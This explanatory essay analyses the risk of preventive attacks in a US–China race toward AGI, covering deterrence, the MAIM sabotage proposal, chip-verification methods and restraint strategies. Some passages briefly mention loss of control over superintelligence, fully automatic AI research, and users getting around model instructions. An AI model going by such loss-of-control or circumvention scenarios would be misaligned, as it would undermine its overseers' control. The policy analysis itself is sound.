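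Brundage and Kreps also expect different timetables. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little remains of the uncertain period that Kreps wants to shorten.

Both of them want rivals to see more of each other's work, but a race gives each side a reason to hide it. Kreps concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its progress when its rival does not. Her proposal therefore needs openness as well as speed, because a fast, secret race would leave governments just as uncertain as before, with less time to resolve their doubts.

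### Why leaders might hold back

Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state attacks without proof because its rival could be arming in secret, assumes that the attacker could bear the losses of war. That is much less likely when the rival has nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race would make war more likely in several ways, but they give reasons to doubt that it would lead to a deliberate preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so they think leaders without concrete evidence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing that over research that looks harmless.

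Under the decision rule, the case for attacking depends heavily on the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a rival's AGI would do 100 units of harm, a strike would have a 0.5 chance of stopping it, and a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm. If the strike brought a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, the expected harm from war would be 10 units, and attacking would make sense if the probability that the threat was real exceeded 0.2. At a 5 percent risk, the expected harm would be 50 units and the threshold would rise to 1, so even a government certain of the threat would gain nothing by attacking. But if a leader thought a rival's AGI would be as bad as a nuclear war, the threshold at that same 5 percent risk would drop to 0.1.

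The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think the United States or China might take such a risk to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if one could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. American leaders had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, so if the comparison holds, clear evidence of an AI breakthrough could be more dangerous than uncertainty about one.

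Doubt is less of an obstacle to covert sabotage, as the Stuxnet operation showed. States already hack one another routinely, while bombing a rival's civilian AI sites is far outside accepted conduct, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A worried government might therefore begin with a cyberattack. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, expects that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to draw a nuclear response, but neither side can know in advance which attacks those are.

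Governments may also be unsure of their own strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already broken into its systems. James Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies much of the theory of preventive war, thinks fear of hackers could make war slightly less likely, because commanders who suspect that someone has penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. Both effects are plausible, depending on whether commanders consider that their own weapons may fail.

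An attack on AI sites could also come during a war that started over something else. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and an AI race would add to the tension there. Once Americans and Chinese were fighting, bombing data centers would seem less extreme. The Johnson administration reasoned similarly in September 1964, when it decided to consider attacking China's nuclear sites only if war broke out for another reason.

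### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country a safe way to attack a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak state can make an invasion too dangerous. The United States cannot safely overthrow North Korea's government, even though North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. A country that used AGI to make its economy enormous would face the same problem.

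To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a rival had 200 warheads and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one survived.

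A perfect defense would be harder still. The rival could add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a bomb into the country before a war began. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. AI might break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, but a government can disconnect those computers from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

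If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence would reduce the risk of a preventive attack in two ways. A state with nuclear weapons would have less to fear from a rival's AGI, and so less reason to attack. It is also dangerous to attack a rival that has nuclear weapons of its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon doubts this but cannot rule it out, since nobody knows what such a system could do. He answers that no policy could protect against a system if people may imagine it having any ability they like. But his examples show that a rival would have many ways to respond, and that building new weapons takes factories and time, however good the design.

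Fearon's argument does not cover every danger. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory that its rival considers less than vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. A leader could also act on a mistaken fear of AGI. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

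### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on when AGI arrives and what it can do than on what leaders expect. A government might start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible, or ignore a real danger because its advisers thought the technology was overrated.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine four factors that would affect how likely leaders are to attack: how far they expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond closely to harm, chance of success and cost in the decision rule, and the fourth is a judgment about the rival's intent. The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive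 economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever develops it first will stay ahead.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three hypothetical scenarios and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept both conclusions. The difference fits the decision rule, because a state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might have better weapons to attack with. A state trying to stop the first AGI would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that was already ahead.

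The study leaves government advisers with a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but withholding this seems irresponsible, as Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 430*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is building such systems and often warns about their power. He thinks the risk would be lower if AI spread slowly through economies and armies, because a state that was behind would feel it had time to catch up.

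Western researchers mostly report that Chinese leaders do not see AGI as an approaching catastrophe. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

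China might even be content for the United States to reach AGI first. Mueller suggests that it could plan to copy the technology quickly and put it to better use, in which case it would benefit from spying on American laboratories but not from destroying them. But these are outsiders' readings of Chinese thinking, and a government that did fear American AGI would have reason to hide it. If Chinese leaders dismissed the danger for years and then saw proof that they were wrong, their earlier skepticism could also make the shock worse, because they might think they had very little time left to act.

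American leaders talk more as if the race could be decisive. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended pursuing AGI through a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements may be meant mainly to win support for spending. But if Burdette and Demelash are right, a leading country that believed the race could be decisive might attack to protect its lead, so the danger doesn't come only from countries that are behind.

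### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because they expected the country that was behind in AI to attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, since the rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. They want to make this expectation explicit so that nobody tries for a monopoly on superintelligence.

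The threatened responses escalate from espionage, which shows how far a rival has got, to covert operations that spoil the training of a model, and then to open physical attacks on data centers and their power supplies. A state would start with espionage and escalate only if its rival carried on.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, a state threatens to attack before a rival finishes its work, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That example shows that states do attack programs they fear, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

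Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat is credible. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the best hardware is in a few enormous buildings and depends on fragile supply chains. Their reply is stronger if the attacker's aim is narrow. Disrupting one company's training run might require damaging a single site, but stopping a country's AI research would mean attacking dozens of sites, perhaps for years.

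The critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose finishing would be worth 100 units and the attempt costs 20. If a successful attack destroyed only the project, trying would be worthwhile unless the chance of such an attack was above 80 percent. If the attack also did 50 units of damage to the rest of the country, the threshold would fall to about 53 percent. A stronger deterrent would therefore have to threaten much more than the AI project, which would bring the two countries closer to war.

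Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if a rival continued its project. This is more modest and more convincing than the claim that MAIM would prevent superintelligence. The rival would have to spend money protecting its sites, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would also learn more about its intentions.

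### Where would the line be?

A threat to attack works best if the rival knows what would trigger it. The RAND critics see no obvious threshold in AI development and doubt that intelligence gathering would be good enough to justify a war. They fear that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", resulting in a "hair-trigger balance".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automatic AI research as the threshold, but they also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

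That example is weak evidence for MAIM. A country's leaders know whether they have ordered an attack on a power grid, but may not know when their own companies' research has become fully automatic. AI agents already do a lot of the engineering at AI companies. People could hand over the remaining tasks one at a time, and a rival would struggle to tell which one made the research fully automatic. Delaney notes that the United States could also enlarge its data centers and training runs in small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke an attack.

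Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that minor sabotage could serve as a warning to a rival that it had gone too far. They also say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. The general risk of losing its work might deter a company, but sabotage cannot serve as a warning if it looks like an accident. The designers of Stuxnet, for example, wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves.

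Mazarr thinks the lack of a threshold in AI progress also makes an attack less tempting. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, faster in some fields than others, so no single moment would give one country total power or force a rival to act. He would rely on restraint and resilience instead of threats. But he concedes that leaders might act differently if they began to expect a sudden change. Gradual progress also does less to discourage an attack if a state that is slowly falling behind concludes its position will only get worse.

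Delaney breaks the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent.

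The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China would attack or sabotage American AI and the United States would not back down. The RAND critics fear this outcome, though it would not necessarily mean war, since Delaney counts cyberattacks as attacks. The estimates are one researcher's judgments. Lowering them all by 10 points would reduce the chance that MAIM works as intended to 15 percent, and raising them all by 10 points would increase it to 39 percent.

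Other countries might be more willing than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of either sabotaging the leaders in AI or stealing their models. A threat to damage Russia's own AI projects would do little to deter it.

### Should the United States prepare to intervene?

Most of this debate imagines China trying to stop American AI. An August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, a Washington research institute, instead recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough even though American models are ahead. If it did, he writes, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before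 China had finished it.

Stokes does not assume that AGI would bring instant dominance, because the country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and this might prove too expensive or fail. The United States would therefore have time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough, which weakens the case for a preventive strike. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI, which would be less dangerous than bombing it.

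The report divides the race into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or nobody can observe it. A president might then have plans for a phase that intelligence agencies could not recognize. To reduce this problem, the report recommends tracking the resources that go into AGI and the performance of leading systems.

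An exercise that rehearses strikes on a rival's data centers could make leaders more cautious. Robert Johnson's State Department studies of an attack on China's nuclear sites helped make the case against attacking. But officials under Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson worked in secret. If China learned that the United States was rehearsing strikes on its data centers, it might hide more of its work or prepare to strike first, and the uncertainty would grow.

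### Models, games and a real attack

No state is known to have attacked another to stop an AI breakthrough, so researchers rely on models and simulations. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. The game begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, each country might gain 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a country that sabotages a cooperating rival gains 4 and leaves it with nothing. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

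Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each made the competition less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Cooperation became possible when he included dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The model shows that two governments could choose sabotage without any misunderstanding. Root varied the weapons and the risks but not how well each side can see the other, so the model does not settle whether uncertainty raises or lowers the risk of an attack.

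Another RAND model treats the race as a decision about whether to speed up, in which states weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Such models can show what follows from a leader's beliefs, but their users have to supply those beliefs as assumptions.

Simulations with human players come closer to showing how officials might handle doubtful claims. In a scenario described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, China has a crash program to build advanced AI, and an American company asks Washington for support. The players had to judge whether claims about AI were true. The Chinese program's timetable depended on some of these claims, and the company made others to support its request. An official in that position would have to allow for the company's interests, just as one judging the Air Force's estimates during the missile gap had to allow for the Air Force's.

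The players often favored more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies move faster, much as the United States had responded to the supposed missile gap by building missiles. This is weak evidence that governments may respond to uncertainty by racing rather than attacking. But the players had been asked for help, which made supporting industry an obvious answer, and they didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices.

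In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf, the only real test of whether data centers can survive a war. The attacks showed that a state can hit such buildings, but Iran was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop an AI breakthrough. The data centers were also in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas if the United States or China attacked the other's data centers, it would be striking a nuclear power.

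## Can a state prove to a rival that it is not close to a breakthrough?

A government that fears an attack on its AI program might try to show that the program is less advanced than its rival thinks. This can be hard, as Saddam Hussein found when he failed to convince other governments that he had destroyed his weapons. A single photograph can prove that a program exists, but to rule one out, the rival would have to search everywhere it could be hidden. The search would also expose secrets and show the rival what to bomb. Some researchers are therefore looking for ways to inspect AI programs while revealing less. Others want to make a rival's lead less frightening, so that countries need less proof.

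### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect most tests from abroad, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Washington asked to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors seven times a year. Khrushchev offered three visits, and his government suspected that the inspectors would spy.

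Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. If the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have had a 4 percent chance of reaching it, and seven would have had a 10 percent chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would have been 37 and 68 percent. The four extra inspections therefore helped most against a country that planned to cheat repeatedly.

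The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and they never settled on how many to allow. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where checking compliance would have required inspectors.

Better seismology reduced the number of tremors that inspectors might need to check. The United States had already lowered its demand from about 20 inspections a year in 1960, partly because its scientists found that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. They later learned to compare the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that pass through its interior, because an explosion makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar size. They could also ignore very deep tremors, since nobody can bury a bomb that deep. If such methods had cut the 70 unexplained tremors to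 10, three inspections would have had a 30 percent chance of finding a single test, three times the chance that seven had before. Seismographs in other countries also revealed no Soviet military secrets.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on a worldwide network of sensors, with inspections as a backup. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But a country might muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. Opponents raised doubts about verification when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

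### What would a state have to prove about AI?

Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country trying to reassure its rivals about its AI would have to prove both that the AI systems they know about are not dangerous and that it has no powerful systems they don't know about. Proving the second might require tracking computing capacity across the whole country.

Even an inventory of a country's chips would not show how close it was to a breakthrough, because the inventory cannot reveal a better training method that nobody has used yet. Inspectors could more realistically confirm that nobody had carried out a very large training run.

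Daley examines a hypothetical agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side some warning without limiting anyone's progress.

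The records could also reveal how a company trains its models or which sites matter most to its government. If the two sides hid those details, more doubt would remain. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot cheating, but would also help them infer secrets from data that looks harmless. Opponents at home could use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley therefore warns that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

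He also notes that a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. The agreement would be easiest to reach when neither side expected a decisive advantage, which is also when a preventive attack is less likely.

### How inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways for countries to check on one another's AI and estimates how ready those methods were as of November 2024.

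| Method | What it could confirm | How a state might evade it | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centers | Declared chips are where their owner says | Smuggle in chips and never declare them | Could start at once, given access |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | Extract a chip's secret key and fake its location | Needed more secure chips |
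| Accounting for chips' working time | Too little time is unexplained for a banned training run | Disguise the work or split it among sites | Needed a computing site that both sides trust |
| Limiting connections between chips | A site cannot efficiently join a large training run | Train at an undeclared site | Needed minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Chips are doing the declared work | Tamper with the processors | Under two years for one version |
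| Testing models on secure chips | The tested model is the one in use | Break the chips' security | Simple versions expected soon |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claim, including about secret projects | Threaten or coach employees | Already in use in other fields |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Inspectors could do this because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. They would also count existing chips, install cameras where the chips are kept and check that none are removed. They could still miss chips that had already been smuggled into a country.

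Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner could delay a reply but not speed it up. The chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key that could not be copied, because anyone with a copy could answer from somewhere else. The method would not locate the chip precisely enough for a rival to aim a missile at it, which makes it the closest equivalent in AI to detecting nuclear tests with seismographs abroad.

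Inspectors can rule out a banned training run by accounting for so much of the chips' time that too little is left for the run. Suppose the run needs 50 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A site with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 60 percent of that time, about 35 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too little for the run. But two such sites would together have 70 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. A single site would also have enough if better algorithms halved the compute needed.

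Inspectors could check what chips did by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data center that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring electricity use would reveal fewer secrets, but a well-funded government could probably disguise its work.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could allow groups of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. The inspectors would have to visit the building but would not need to see any code. However, a site limited to running finished models could still run thousands of AI researchers, so this method would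 not prevent the fully automatic research that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

A secure processor could record what a chip does and check it against the declared work without showing inspectors the details. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still cited an estimate that the technology might need "several years".

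Insiders could reveal things that chips don't record, such as an unused discovery or a secret project. But an employee who speaks up may face prison, and a government could plant a false witness or coach a real one. Insiders' stories also need checking, as the United States learned from Curveball, an Iraqi defector who lied about biological weapons.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, because physical access can replace technology that is not ready. But governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable data centers, so the methods that are ready now are mostly those that would reveal the most to the rival.

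### The dead zone

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think this conflict makes ordinary arms control unworkable for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look almost the same and the technology is used in nearly everything a country does. Inspectors would have to examine code and data to tell the uses apart, which would also show them information about the country's armed forces and industries.

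Nuclear power falls outside the dead zone even though it is dual-use. An inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology is confined to a few special sites. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

They expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. A warship is easy to identify partly because its crew needs somewhere to live, but a cargo ship steered by AI could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

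Governments can sometimes make weapons easier to distinguish from similar technology by changing how they deploy them. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles in much the same way as the rockets that launched satellites. By the 1970s they had put many missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. This made missiles easier to identify, although neither government did it to help inspectors.

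Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI countries and companies form a cartel that would deliberately do the same for AI. Its members would put digital identifiers in military AI systems, run them on special hardware or separate networks, and build them so people could follow their reasoning. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. American chemical companies supported the ban on chemical weapons for this reason, when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

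Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the plan can work only if cheating brings no more than a small, brief advantage and the rules do not expose important company secrets. If a government believed that whoever first developed AGI could disarm everyone else, it would have too much to gain by cheating.

The identifiers would also do little to calm a rival that feared a breakthrough at a commercial laboratory. They could show that a missile used military AI, but not how capable a company's next model was. Vaynman and Volpe assume that companies will announce their advances for commercial reasons, but AI companies use powerful models internally before releasing them.

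### Promising not to use it

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals about its intentions instead of its capability, by trying to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival even if it could. They call this a strategy of restraint.

A government's assurances alone would not be convincing, because a government planning an attack would give the same ones. Gestures that involve a sacrifice have a similar weakness. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a peaceful government and 150 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive one also hopes to dominate its rivals later. Both would accept a loss of 30 to make a gesture that prevented the attack, so rivals could not tell from the gesture which kind of government they faced.

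A promise is more believable if the country making it would lose something by breaking it. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and losing a sum that seems enormous today might seem trivial after years of rapid growth. A new president might also have different aims, or the current president's aims might change once domination became possible.

Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, although users often find ways around such instructions. It could limit the use of AI within the government and appoint officials with a record of caution. Congress could take more control over decisions to use force, but it would have to write the law carefully. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved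 members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack carried out by AI might involve no service members and end sooner.

Some of these signals could backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were coming.

More radically, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to this now. An American government with powerful AI might also try to capture the chips, though it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

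They concede that a rival certain the United States will gain overwhelming power may not believe any promise. A less certain rival needs less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give a country such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The chance of all three is 10 percent. If the rival would attack at anything above 8 percent, persuading it to lower the 40 percent estimate to 20 would reduce the combined chance to 5 percent and prevent the attack. If the rival were certain that AI can give such power and that the United States will get it first, the same reassurance would leave the combined chance at 20 percent, still above its threshold.

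Mazarr would begin with a narrower promise, a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for this to be enough.

### Making a rival's lead less frightening

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI might do. It would mainly do this by making its AI industry harder to disable and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable.

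The strategy changes two parts of the decision rule, and neither country would have to prove anything to the other. If the United States could counter a rival's AI, it would have less to fear from a Chinese breakthrough. For a strike that costs 10 and has a 0.5 chance of success, cutting the expected harm from 100 to 40 raises the probability needed to justify an attack from 0.2 to 0.5. A sturdier American AI industry would also make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed. If China's chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.25, with the harm still at 100, its threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

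The strategy works only if the country that is behind has time to recover. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a resilient country could fall behind early and still come out ahead. But RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) warns that an early lead in AGI might reinforce itself and become permanent economic dominance. In that case, surviving the first few years would only postpone defeat, and a government that expected this would still have a reason to attack.

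Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may resist paying for protection that makes them less efficient. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller acknowledges that the government has only limited influence over these companies.

Resilience can also conflict with openness. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start gathering AI chips in fewer places early, so that they are easier to track. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that one attack cannot destroy it. This would make a country safer from bombing, but it would also make it harder for a rival to rule out a secret project. Backup power, spare equipment and better computer security avoid this problem because they protect a site without concealing it. Mueller finds such measures attractive because they give a rival little to fear.

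### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any of these inspection schemes. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

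The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. It said both leaders had accepted the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's State Council called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said that officials would discuss risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would take place by or in November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

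Talks like these could prepare the way for inspections, and the incident channel could be useful sooner. The superpowers set up their first hotline in June 1963, the same year they failed to agree on inspections. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's systems by accident, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating the break-in as an attack. But China or the United States could say that none of its companies is close to AGI just as easily if that were false.
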